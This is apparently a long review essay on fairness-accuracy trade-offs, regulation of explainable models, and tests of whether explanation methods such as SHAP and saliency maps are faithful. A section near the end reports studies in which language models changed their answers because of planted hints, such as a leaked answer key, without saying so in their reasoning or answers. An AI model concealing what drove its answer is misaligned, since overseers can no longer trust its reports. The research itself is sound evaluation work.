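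Corbett-Davies and colleagues estimated the size of this effect for 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida, using data that ProPublica had collected to investigate COMPAS. They trained their own risk model and compared rules that each detained 30% of defendants. They estimated that released defendants would commit 9% more violent crime under demographic parity than under the unrestricted rule, and 7% more under equal false positive rates. The unrestricted rule would have released 17% of the people detained under demographic parity.

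The unrestricted rule also detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among those who did not go on to reoffend, it detained 32% of black defendants and 14% of white defendants. Many of those detentions would count as accidents in the broad sense, so a comparison of the rules should include them as well as the 9%.

In *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) found that making models fairer caused almost no loss of accuracy in four quite different settings. Three were projects with public bodies, and the fourth used public data from an American charity.

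| Setting | Whom or what the model selects | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson County, Kansas | 500 people at risk of returning to jail, for mental health outreach | Race and ethnicity |
| San José, California | 500 apartment buildings and similar properties likely to have serious safety violations, for inspection | Richer and poorer neighbourhoods |
| San Salvador, El Salvador | 10,000 students at risk of dropping out, for support | Students of normal age for their grade and older ones |
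| DonorsChoose, a crowdfunding site | 1,000 classroom projects at risk of missing their funding goal, for advice | Poorer schools and others |

In each setting the researchers measured accuracy by precision, the share of selected cases that had the problem. They measured fairness by comparing recall, the share of all cases with the problem that the model selected, between groups. They wanted recall to be equal so that people in need had the same chance of getting help whatever their group. Before any correction, recall for white people in Johnson County was about 50% higher than for others, and the gap among students in El Salvador was larger.

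The researchers left each model's scores unchanged and set a separate cut-off for each group, chosen so that recall was equal and the total number selected stayed the same. They chose the cut-offs using one period's data and tested them on a later period, much as an agency would have to. This simple correction greatly reduced the gaps, and precision never changed by more than one percentage point, or five people on a list of 500.

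These results are compatible with the estimates from Florida. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest that the loss of accuracy was small because resources were scarce. When a programme can help only a few people, the cut-off is high and there are many true cases just above and just below it. Suppose the correction removes 20 people who each have a 50% chance of needing help and adds 20 who each have a 48% chance. On average, the new list includes 0.4 fewer people who need help. The Florida rules detained nearly a third of defendants and required swaps between people whose risks could differ a lot. Rodolfa and colleagues therefore expect larger losses of accuracy where resources are less limited, or where the data predict much less well for one group than for another.

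They also chose a fairness measure that suited programmes offering help. Demographic parity might have reduced accuracy more. In *Machine Learning Can Be Fair and Accurate*, Aupperlee (2021) quotes Ghani as saying that developers have to design for both goals deliberately and that "off-the-shelf systems won't work". The four settings are good evidence that the loss of accuracy can be negligible, but a bank that approves three quarters of its applicants is more like the Florida courts.

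### When the labels are wrong

All these figures measure accuracy against recorded outcomes. If the records are biased against one group, a model can match them closely and still be wrong about the people they describe. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, proved that a fairness constraint can make a model more accurate in this situation.

Suppose the best possible rule would approve 80 applicants from group B, of whom 60 would repay and 20 would default. The bank's records wrongly mark half of the 60 as defaulters. The data then contain 30 repayments and 50 defaults, so a model trained to match the data will refuse all 80. Now suppose the model must also satisfy equal opportunity, which means approving the same share of recorded good borrowers in both groups. To refuse every good borrower in group B, it would have to refuse every good borrower in group A too. Group A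 is larger and its records are accurate, so this would create far more errors than it removed. The model that best fits the data and satisfies the constraint is the best possible rule, which approves the 80.

The proof covers records that leave out some of group B's cases as well as records that mislabel them, but it works only under fairly strict assumptions:

- The true rate of good outcomes is the same in both groups.
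- The best possible rule makes errors at the same rate in both groups, and the errors are random.
- The amount of data is unlimited.
- The disadvantaged group is not too large and the outcomes are not too unpredictable. For example, the result holds for any amount of such bias, short of erasing the good cases altogether, if group B is at most a third of the population and the best rule errs in less than a quarter of cases.

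The choice of constraint also matters. Equalised odds recovers the best rule when good borrowers from group B are only missing from the data, but not when the data label some of them as defaulters, because the best rule then appears to approve too many defaulters in group B. Demographic parity fails even when good borrowers are only missing. A regulator who chose a measure because it sounded fair could easily end up with one that does not correct for the errors in the data.

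*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma, 2023) extends the result to other constraints, kinds of bias and populations. The general version still assumes that the most accurate model on unbiased data is fair. This assumption reconciles the proof with the restricted-set argument. If the truly best model is in R, the restriction rules out only worse models, including the one that the biased data would have favoured. If the groups truly differ, the best model may lie outside R, and the constraint can then reduce accuracy.

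Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, apply this kind of reasoning to COMPAS. They trained ordinary models on the Broward County data and compared the most accurate one with one adjusted for demographic parity, measuring errors against actual rearrests. Among black defendants, the adjustment reduced one type of error from 63 to 2 but increased the other from 107 to 250, so total errors rose from 170 to 252. Among all other defendants, the total rose from 151 to 172. A version adjusted for equalised odds gave equivalent results. The article calls the type of error that increased "false positives", which it first defines as people wrongly labelled high-risk but later treats as reoffenders whom the model would release. The totals are the same under either definition.

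Cofone and Khern-am-nuai nevertheless deny that fairness really reduces accuracy here, because rearrest is a biased measure of reoffending. They cite figures showing that black Americans make up an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users but 29% of people arrested for drug offences. A model that predicts rearrest will partly predict whom the police choose to arrest, so some of the adjusted model's extra "errors" may be correct predictions of people's behaviour.

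That is a good reason to distrust the simple error count, but it doesn't establish that the adjusted model is more accurate. Nobody has a record of who really reoffended, and the bias in arrests would have to be large enough to explain 82 additional errors among black defendants alone. Blum and Stangl's proof doesn't show this either, because it covers neither demographic parity nor equalised odds when labels are wrong. Corbett-Davies and colleagues counted only rearrests for violent crime, for which the comparison with drug use is less relevant, although Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that those arrests are biased too.

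A second argument depends less on the labels. It is based on work by Emily Black and colleagues on model multiplicity, the finding that a prediction problem nearly always has several equally accurate models. Rudin makes a similar point about readable models. If several models are equally accurate, one may treat groups more equally, and a developer who searches for it can reduce the disparity without losing accuracy. The search may not reach parity, however, and in the COMPAS data the models became steadily less accurate as the gap closed.

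The problem of labels is even clearer in lending. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also describe an earlier study that trained a model on American mortgage decisions from 2019. Adjusting it for demographic parity cut the gap in approval rates from 17.4 to about 1.5 percentage points. Approvals rose from 4,722 to 12,494 for black applicants and from 148,611 to 157,679 for everyone else. Accuracy fell by about 3 points overall and by almost 15 for black applicants. But the data record lenders' decisions, so "accuracy" means agreement with them. Approving an applicant whom the lender refused counts as an error, even if the applicant would have repaid. One would need to know who repaid to tell whether the adjustment caused more bad loans or corrected unjustified refusals.

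### Two economic models of mandated explanation

The studies discussed so far assume that a requirement doesn't change anyone's behaviour. Economists have also asked how companies would respond to a requirement, and whether a regulator should want one.

*Unpacking the Black Box* (Blattner, Nelson and Spiess, 2021) considers a regulator who oversees a lender. The lender wants accurate predictions, while the regulator wants something slightly different, such as smaller gaps between groups or more caution about a recession. The regulator can understand only a simple summary of the lender's model. It can either ban complex models and dictate a simple one, or allow a complex model and set limits on what the summary may show.

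To compare the options, let f(x) be the prediction the lender would choose for an applicant with credit file x, and g(x) the one the regulator would prefer. The summary is a linear formula, b·s, where s is a short list of facts from the file and b is the weight on each. If the two sides disagree about the right prediction for the same applicant, the regulator does better with the complex model exactly when

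min E[(f(x) − g(x) − b·s)²] < min E[(g(x) − b·s)²]

where E is the average over applicants and each side uses the weights that make it smallest. The left side is the part of the disagreement that the summary fails to capture and the regulator therefore cannot control. The right side is the error that comes from replacing the regulator's preferred predictions with a simple formula. (The theorem also allows a different list of facts on each side.) A ban on complexity makes sense only if the disagreement is large and hard to summarise, or if a simple formula would predict well anyway.

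If the two sides agree about individual predictions and differ only in which populations they care about, the ban is always worse. Blattner and colleagues illustrate this with a hospital that buys a testing model from a vendor. A flexible model can use both high blood pressure and a diagnosed heart condition, and give the right risk for each combination. If the hospital makes the vendor leave out the heart condition, the weight on blood pressure has to account for both, and the right weight depends on how often the two occur together. A simple model fitted to the vendor's patients may therefore be wrong for the hospital's.

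A test of the theory used about 300,000 credit files of people who opened a credit card in 2012, with 518 variables per person. Without regulation, the lender's model was 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve applicants from the majority group than from minorities. A very simple model reduced the gap by only 1 point and predicted defaults considerably worse. A complex model regulated through a general-purpose summary had a gap of 0.9 points. When the summary focused on the variables most closely related to group membership, the gap almost disappeared and predictions remained good.

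These results favour targeted explanations over a ban on complex models, but the theory assumes that the lender obeys the limits, that the summary is calculated exactly from the lender's model, and that the regulator knows as much about the applicants as the lender does. The theory also leaves out people using an explanation to find a bug or overrule a bad decision, so it understates the value of readable models if they help people do those things. The test measures defaults only among people who had already obtained a card, which is a common problem with credit data.

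In *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022) look at competition instead. In their model, two companies sell a product that relies on AI, such as loans. Each company decides how much to explain, then chooses the product's quality, which can include its AI's accuracy, and then sets a price. Customers differ in how much they value quality and explanations. A regulator can require a certain level of explanation, make that level optional or leave the market alone.

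Requiring full explanations can leave both companies and customers worse off. If companies can offer different amounts of explanation, they can compete on something other than price, and customers with different tastes can each find something that suits them. A strict requirement takes this away. Requiring some explanation often still improves total welfare, but an optional standard can do about as well. *Regulating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, the version later published in a marketing journal, assumes a regulator who cares only about customers and finds that full explanation can still be the wrong choice. In that case, flexible rules do better than either full transparency or no regulation.

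"Harm" in these titles means a worse deal. Customers in the model value explanations for their own sake, and the model includes no accidents that explanations could prevent. Companies also pay nothing to produce explanations, and outsiders never use them to attack the system. The model therefore can't show whether mandated explanations make products safer. But it suggests that a requirement could indirectly change how much companies invest in accuracy, because they choose quality after deciding how much to explain. Testing a single machine learning system would miss this effect.

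### Why a less accurate system can cause fewer accidents

The restricted-set argument's last assumption was that the loss measures what people care about. If they care about accidents, a model's error rate alone often doesn't measure that, because other safeguards can stop an error from causing harm.

Pai (2025) shows in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* how aviation engineers can take this into account. His example is a warning system that uses a camera and a neural network to spot "No Entry" signs as an aircraft taxis. He starts with an acceptable rate for the hazard, one lost warning per 1,000 flight hours, and works backwards to a limit of two failures per 10,000 flights for the part that contains the network. That part looks for the sign in a sequence of 12 images and needs to find it in only a certain number of them, so missing it in one image may not matter.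 The pilot is also watching for signs, so the accuracy the network needs depends on both the pilot and the rest of the system.

A readable but less accurate model could cause less harm than a complex one if it helps the loan officer or doctor checking its outputs catch more errors. Suppose a complex model is wrong in 5% of cases and the people checking it catch 20% of its errors, so 4% of cases end in harm. If a readable model is wrong in 6% of cases, but its visible reasoning lets the checkers catch 40% of its errors, only 3.6% of cases end in harm. The two systems would be equally safe if the checkers caught a third of the readable model's errors, because two thirds of 6% is 4%.

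These catch rates are invented, and only experiments with real operators can supply true ones. The calculation is also incomplete, because people who overrule a model more often will sometimes overrule it when it is right. With an error rate e, a catch rate c and a share w of correct outputs that people wrongly overturn, the harm rate is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

The table applies this to 10,000 decisions, assuming the checkers overturn 1% of the complex model's correct outputs and 2% of the readable model's.

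| | Complex model | Readable model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 500 | 600 |
| Wrong outputs that nobody catches | 400 | 360 |
| Correct outputs wrongly overturned | 95 | 188 |
| Total harmful decisions | 495 | 548 |

The readable model is now worse, even though the checkers catch twice the share of its errors. It would keep its advantage only if the checkers overturned no more than about 1.4% of its correct outputs. This limit is hard to meet because most of the outputs they see are correct, so a small increase in unjustified doubt produces many new mistakes.

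The totals count all harmful decisions equally, although they are seldom equally bad. In cancer screening, for example, a missed tumour is usually much worse than an unnecessary scan, so a hospital might reasonably accept 93 more wrongly overturned outputs in exchange for 40 fewer uncaught errors.

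## How are explanations tested, and are they true to the model?

The comparison of readable and complex models was based on the assumption that people see the reasoning the model uses. This is true of a scorecard, but someone has to check whether it is true of a post-hoc explanation, because a loan officer who reads a plausible but false explanation may trust the model when it is wrong.

Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, argue that no post-hoc explanation of a black box can be completely faithful. If an explanation reproduced everything the model computes, it would be the model, and if people could follow it, the model would not be a black box. That is correct, but it shows only that an explanation must leave something out. An explanation still needs to be right about the things its reader relies on, just as a street map can leave out most of a city but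 needs to be right about the streets.

### What a Shapley value measures

SHAP, which divided the invented applicant's extra risk into 17.5 and 7.5 points, uses a formula from game theory. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as a way to share out a group's winnings according to what each player contributed. Lundberg and Lee turned it into an explanation method in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). For feature i out of n features, the share is

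φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S is a set of features other than i, v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present, and the sum runs over every possible S, including the empty set. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i. The second bracket is the change in the model's output when i is added to S. The result is feature i's average contribution over all orderings.

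Suppose the output is 10 with neither of two features, 30 with A alone, 20 with B alone and 60 with both.

| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 20 | 30 |
| B, then A | 40 | 10 |
| Average | 30 | 20 |

A alone adds 20 and B alone adds 10, but together they add 50, so the other 20 comes from the combination. The formula splits that 20 evenly, which gives A a share of 30 and B a share of 20.

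*From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (2025) notes that this is the only way to divide the total that has four properties: the shares add up to the total, a feature that never changes the output gets nothing, two features that always contribute equally get equal shares, and the shares for a sum of two models are the sums of the shares for each. These are good reasons to prefer the formula for dividing credit. But someone who reads that A's share is 30 may want to know how much the total would fall if A disappeared, which is 40.

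Software also needs a rule for what "without A" means, because most models need a value for every input. It can fill the gap with values from randomly chosen people, which may create impossible applicants, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years in the same job. Or it can use values from people who resemble the applicant in other respects, but then a feature that the model ignores can get a large share because it is correlated with one that the model uses. With 20 features there are also more than a million sets, so programs often estimate the shares from a sample.

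### Which tests could measure harm prevented?

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations of explanations into three levels. In an application-grounded evaluation, experts use the explanation to do all or part of a real task, and researchers measure how well they do it. For example, researchers might record whether doctors catch more errors when making diagnoses. In a human-grounded evaluation, volunteers do a simplified task, such as choosing the better of two explanations or predicting the model's output from an explanation. A functionally-grounded evaluation has no participants, and researchers calculate a stand-in for quality, such as how few features an explanation uses.

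Only an application-grounded evaluation that counts bad outcomes can measure harm prevented. Tests of faithfulness are functionally grounded. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider functionally grounded evaluation most suitable once experiments with people have validated a type of explanation. They also accept it for immature methods and where experiments would be unethical. They think some systems need no explanation at all, such as aircraft collision avoidance, which works without human intervention.

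Faithfulness tests are still worth running because an explanation that misdescribes the model can help a doctor catch errors only by luck. Testing could save a hospital the cost of a trial on a method that fails, although passing does not show whether a method reduces harm.

### Removing inputs and scrambling weights

The most direct test of an explanation is to remove the inputs it ranks highest. For an image, a researcher blanks out the highest-ranked tenth of the pixels, runs the model again, and compares the fall in its output with the fall after blanking out random pixels. If the ranking is faithful, the first fall should be much larger. But the model was not trained on images with missing pixels, so its output may fall because the image is unusual, even if the missing pixels were unimportant.

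One remedy, which Hooker and colleagues call "Remove and Retrain", is to train a new model without the top-ranked inputs and measure how much accuracy it loses. But the new model may get the same information from other inputs. If a bank removes missed payments, the retrained model may stay accurate by using the applicant's credit score, even though the original model relied on missed payments. The test also requires access to the model and its training data, which an outside inspector may not have.

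In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether explanations depend on the model at all. A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image, drawn as a picture that highlights the important pixels. The researchers produced a map for a trained image classifier, then replaced the weights in the top layer with random numbers and produced another map. They continued layer by layer until nothing the model had learned was left. A map that describes what the model learned should change drastically as the weights are randomized.

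Maps of the plain gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in each pixel would alter the output, changed when the researchers randomized the network's weights. So did maps from GradCAM, which uses the network's last image-processing layer. Maps from Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method, hardly changed even when every weight was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without a trained model. A third group of methods gave mixed results. In maps from Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, a bird was still visible after the researchers had scrambled many layers. However, the signs of the attributions, which separate evidence for an answer from evidence against it, no longer matched the originals.

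In a second test the researchers shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 0 might carry the label 7, and trained a model until it had memorised more than 95% of them. The model could only guess on new images, but Guided Backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of each digit. A radiologist shown this kind of map would see an outlined lung whether or not the model had learned anything about lungs.

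The weight-scrambling test can also underrate a method, because when a picture contains a single object, a good map and a useless one will both highlight it. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) instead used images with two objects and trained one model to recognise the first and another to recognise the second. The maps highlighted whichever object determined the label and looked different from those of a random model. Guided Backpropagation passed this version of the test. Since a method's score depends partly on the pictures, developers should test it on the kind of images they plan to use it for, such as chest X-rays.

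### When methods disagree

A developer who doesn't know the right explanation can at least compare several. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method for the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

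The researchers then compared six methods on four data sets. On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same positions. On images, SHAP and LIME ranked image regions similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. LIME fits a simple linear model to the large model's outputs around a single case. But for individual pixels, the correlation between Integrated Gradients and a smoothed version of the gradient was 0.001. The researchers also showed practitioners conflicting explanations and asked how they chose between them. In 86% of the answers, practitioners described an arbitrary rule, such as using a favourite method, or said they didn't know.

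Disagreement between explanation methods matters most where the law requires the principal reasons for a decision, as American credit law does. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compared SHAP and LIME on a credit-risk model and found that they shared eight of their top ten features but ordered them quite differently. The feature LIME ranked first, home ownership, came eleventh under SHAP. These rankings were across many applicants, but if rankings for individual applicants differ as much, the reasons in a refusal letter could depend on which method the lender used.

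*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such results don't show that either method is wrong. Two methods may compute different quantities, for instance because they compare the applicant with different baselines, in which case they need not agree. A method that gives a different order each time it runs with the same settings is more worrying. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), LIME's results varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs as SHAP's. Running LIME again usually changed its attributions more than replacing exact ages with age bands did.

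### What attributions cannot reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some common uses of attributions are not guaranteed to beat guessing. Their theorem covers methods with two properties, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. First, the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for a given input and its average output. Second, if the model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would have had alone.

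Suppose a bank predicts default from income alone, and its model estimates a 30% risk for one applicant and 20% on average. The attribution must assign the whole 10-point difference to income. Because the attribution depends only on the applicant's estimate and the average, it is the same whether a slightly higher income would raise this applicant's estimated risk, lower it or leave it unchanged. The applicant therefore can't learn from it whether earning more would help.

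The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. For any attribution and any behaviour near a given case, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains one that has both. Suppose someone uses only the attribution to decide between two descriptions of the model's behaviour. In the worst case,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity is the probability of detecting a behaviour that is present and specificity is the probability of correctly ruling out one that is absent. Tossing a coin achieves 50% for both, which is already on this limit.

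A worst case might be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained small neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether explanation methods could tell if raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. They found the true answers by changing the feature by up to 10% of its range and recording the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on images.

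The paper recommends testing the model directly. For example, a developer can check whether a model uses a watermark by changing the watermark many times and recording the outputs. For ten pixels and a model whose output changes no faster than its inputs, about 20,000 runs would detect a small effect more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. This is practical for many models, but the developer has to suspect the watermark first. Attributions might still help developers decide what to test, but only experiments with developers can show how often they do.

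In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) gave a computer-checked proof that when features are correlated, no ranking can simultaneously reflect the model, stay the same after retraining and order every feature without ties. Suppose income and debt-to-income ratio carry nearly the same information. One training run may produce a model that relies mostly on income, and another run, identical except for its random starting point, may produce a model that relies mostly on the ratio. Unless the ranking changes between the two runs, it must misdescribe one of the models or report a tie.

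Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public data sets. They recommend averaging attributions over at least 25 retrained models, which makes reversals rare and reports interchangeable features as tied. Averaging suits a developer who wants to know what the data support, but it is less suitable for an accident investigator, who needs to know what the installed model did, whatever a retrained model would have done. The instability is a more serious problem for audits that use SHAP to check whether a model relies on a stand-in for race, because retraining may reverse the finding.

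A developer can also exploit these weaknesses. Krishna and colleagues cite studies showing that a developer can build a biased model whose LIME or SHAP attributions do not reveal the bias. This is possible partly because, as Bilodeau and colleagues proved, the same attribution is compatible with very different model behaviour. An inspector should therefore test the model's decisions rather than accept the developer's attributions as evidence of fairness.

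### Can good predictions certify a model's reasons?

A regulator who might prefer to test only predictions because of these problems can miss a dangerous model, as Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) proved in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*. They start with a reliable model and add a feature that is zero in every test case, such as a sensor signal that appears only in bad weather. A second model is identical except that it gives this feature a large weight. The two models make the same predictions in testing, so they have the same accuracy, calibration (how well stated probabilities match actual frequencies) and coverage (how often a model's set of likely answers includes the right one). When the feature becomes active in use, the second model goes wrong. In a demonstration, the first model's accuracy was then 0.82 and the second's was 0.41.

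Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that certifiers need evidence of how a model reaches its decisions, such as its weights or gradients. A customer who can only send queries to a vendor's system cannot get that evidence. The theorem shows that such pairs of models exist, not that they are common. It also concerns approval before use, and someone who monitors the system after that may notice the feature becoming active.

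The result also gives less support to explainability requirements than the paper's title suggests. SHAP normally replaces a feature's value with values from existing data. If the feature is zero throughout the data, SHAP replaces zero with zero and attributes none of either model's output to it. A bank could therefore explain every test decision faithfully and still miss the fault. Inspecting the weights would expose the fault, as would ordinary robustness testing with unusual inputs.

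### Planted causes and vehicle safety standards

Researchers can judge an explanation most directly when they have set up the right answer themselves. In *Output Type Before Quality*, Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026) altered 1,996 real driving clips in seven ways, such as changing the brightness or adding fog. They measured how far each change moved the path planned by an AI driving system that also gives short written reasons for its actions. They focused on silent failures, in which the end of the path moved by more than a metre but the written reasons stayed the same.

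SHAP's five top-ranked features included the researchers' alteration in 52.9% of the silent failures they examined. In one case, a change in brightness moved the path by 32 metres, but SHAP ranked brightness eighth. SHAP was explaining a separate model that predicted how far the path would move, and that model accounted for only about 12% of the variation, so some of the misses may be due to that model.

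The paper mainly compares explanation methods with the requirements of vehicle safety standards. Priyadershi and colleagues drew 19 criteria from ISO 21448, ISO/PAS 8800 and two other publications, and grouped them into seven stages of a system's life. They scored six types of method on whether their output could, in principle, meet each criterion. One criterion requires a chain of causes leading from a road condition to dangerous behaviour. SHAP fails it because its output is a ranked list of features, which doesn't show how one cause leads to another.

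| Type of method | Criteria met | Partly met | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural causal model (a diagram of causes with estimated effects) | 16 | 3 | 0 |
| Causal tracing | 9 | 7 | 3 |
| Counterfactuals (changes that would reverse an output) | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| SHAP | 4 | 6 | 9 |
| The driving system's written reasons | 3 | 9 | 7 |
| GradCAM | 2 | 3 | 14 |

Causal methods were clearly ahead at three stages: identifying hazards, managing data and investigating incidents. In identifying hazards, a causal model scored 8 out of 8 and the best alternative scored 3. At each of the other four stages, at least one other method did as well or better. The researchers assigned the scores themselves and chose to read the standards' references to causes in a strict statistical sense. They acknowledge that a looser reading would favour causal methods less.

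The driving clips also showed that an output of the right type can still be wrong. The causal model the team fitted to the data linked only three of the seven alterations to changes in the path, or four with a less strict statistical threshold, while a simple comparison of altered and unaltered clips found effects for all seven. When the team tried to infer the cause of a failure from its later effects, they were right 30.4% of the time, slightly less often than if they had always named the most common cause. An investigator who trusted the causal model could have ruled out rain or a blocked sensor when one of them was to blame.

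### Do language models write down what drove the answer?

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, which seems to explain the answer without a separate method. Researchers test this reasoning with another kind of planted cause. They ask a model the same multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a particular option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours it. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

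In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran this test on 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. A written hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Young used two classifiers to assess the reasoning in these cases. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The other classifier searched for telltale words and passed unclear cases to a panel of three language models.

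| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question include an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
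| All | 69.7% | 82.6% |

Rates for individual models, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4, ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models did not consistently do better. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of cases. In a 2025 test by Chen and colleagues, which Young cites, the rate was 39% for DeepSeek-R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young thinks more explicit hints explain part of the difference. Because the results depend so much on the hint and the judge, no single percentage describes how faithful a model's reasoning is. Even at the higher overall rate, the reasoning left out the hint for about one in six changed answers.

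People who see only the final answer are much less likely to learn that a hint changed it than people who also see the reasoning. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 answers that hints had changed. In 32.4% of cases both the reasoning and the answer mentioned the hint, in 55.4% only the reasoning did, and in 11.8% neither did. About two thirds of the answers therefore did not mention the hint. One of the models in Young's study, GPT-OSS-120B, mentioned the hint in 93% of its reasoning and in none of its answers. A hospital that hides the reasoning to simplify the display could therefore remove the only warning its staff would get.

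*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that written reasoning can be faithful even if it omits a hint that influenced the answer. The reasoning is far shorter than the computation behind it, so an omission doesn't make the rest false. The paper also notes that a model may mention a hint while checking its answer even though the hint had no influence. For preventing accidents, however, the omission itself matters, because a doctor can't discount a mistaken note in a patient's file if the explanation doesn't mention that the note changed the recommendation.

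## Do explanations help developers find defects before release?

Developers can use less faithful explanations than doctors can, because developers have time to test an explanation's suggestions before anyone relies on the model. Testing a wrong suggestion wastes some work, but finding a real defect might prevent many accidents. The best-known example of a correct suggestion came from a project to predict which pneumonia patients would die.

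### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers from several institutions trained models to estimate pneumonia patients' risk of death, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe why the project rejected its most accurate models, which were neural networks. On one set of records the networks had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which relies on a simple weighted sum of the inputs. (AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random patient who died than to a random survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.)

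Another model in the project was a list of if-then rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but anyone could read it, and one of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* recounts that the researchers asked the doctors about this rule at the next project meeting. The doctors thought it was probably a true pattern in the data. They considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, so hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients without asthma.

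The model had mistaken an effect of treatment for an effect of asthma. A hospital that followed it would have sent some asthmatic patients home without the care that had kept their death rate low. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern and knew several ways to correct it, but they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed correcting. Pregnant women, for example, might also have received extra care and so looked safe to send home. The researchers used logistic regression instead, which had also learned the asthma pattern, but in a single weight that they could change.

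In 2015 Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's data sets, which covers 14,199 patients. They used a generalised additive model with a few extra terms for pairs of inputs, and its AUC of 0.857 was slightly better than that of the best black box they tried (0.849). The model showed the asthma pattern again, along with two similar ones that the original project had not recognised. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more intensive care, and recommended further investigation.

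Editing such a model is easy. Each input adds to or subtracts from a score, and the model converts the total into a probability:

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A score of −2.2 gives a risk of 10%. Suppose asthma contributes −0.5, a figure invented for this example. An otherwise average patient with asthma scores −2.7 and has a risk of 6%. Deleting the asthma term raises the risk to 10%, and changing it to +0.5 raises it to 15%. If the hospital admits everyone above 8%, either edit would get this patient admitted. But the data are not enough to determine which edit is right, because they include few asthmatic patients who went without intensive care. Related inputs, such as wheezing, may also lower the scores of asthmatic patients, and editing the asthma term would not remove that effect.

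Ordinary testing would probably have missed this defect. Caruana (2022) points out in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that a model scores higher on the test set for predicting that asthmatic patients will survive, because they do. He considers the unedited model good for health insurers, who don't decide on treatment. Testing at a second hospital would not help if doctors there also gave asthmatic patients intensive care. Checking the model's accuracy separately for asthmatic patients would not help either. A trial in which the model decided who went home could have revealed the defect, but only by putting patients at risk.

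This is the strongest case for requiring explanations before release, but the defect was easy to find. The model had only 46 inputs, and the rule was so odd that even someone without medical training would question it. Another model in the same paper, which predicts readmission to hospital, has 3,956 inputs. Caruana and colleagues showed the most important ones for three patients instead of trying to go through them all. No hospital used the neural networks, so it is impossible to say how many deaths the discovery prevented.

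### Source tags, hospital marks and COVID-19

Developers can't read an image classifier as a list of rules, so they use saliency maps, or heatmaps, to see which parts of an image influenced its output. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a neural network with an older type of classifier. Both did very well on a popular collection of 9,963 photographs. For a picture of a horse, the neural network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the older model's heatmap mostly highlighted the lower left corner.

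That corner contained a source tag that appeared on about a fifth of the horse photographs, and nobody had noticed it before. When the researchers cut the tag out, the older model became much less confident that the picture showed a horse. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the model classified the picture as a horse instead of a car. The neural network's output hardly changed when the tag was missing.

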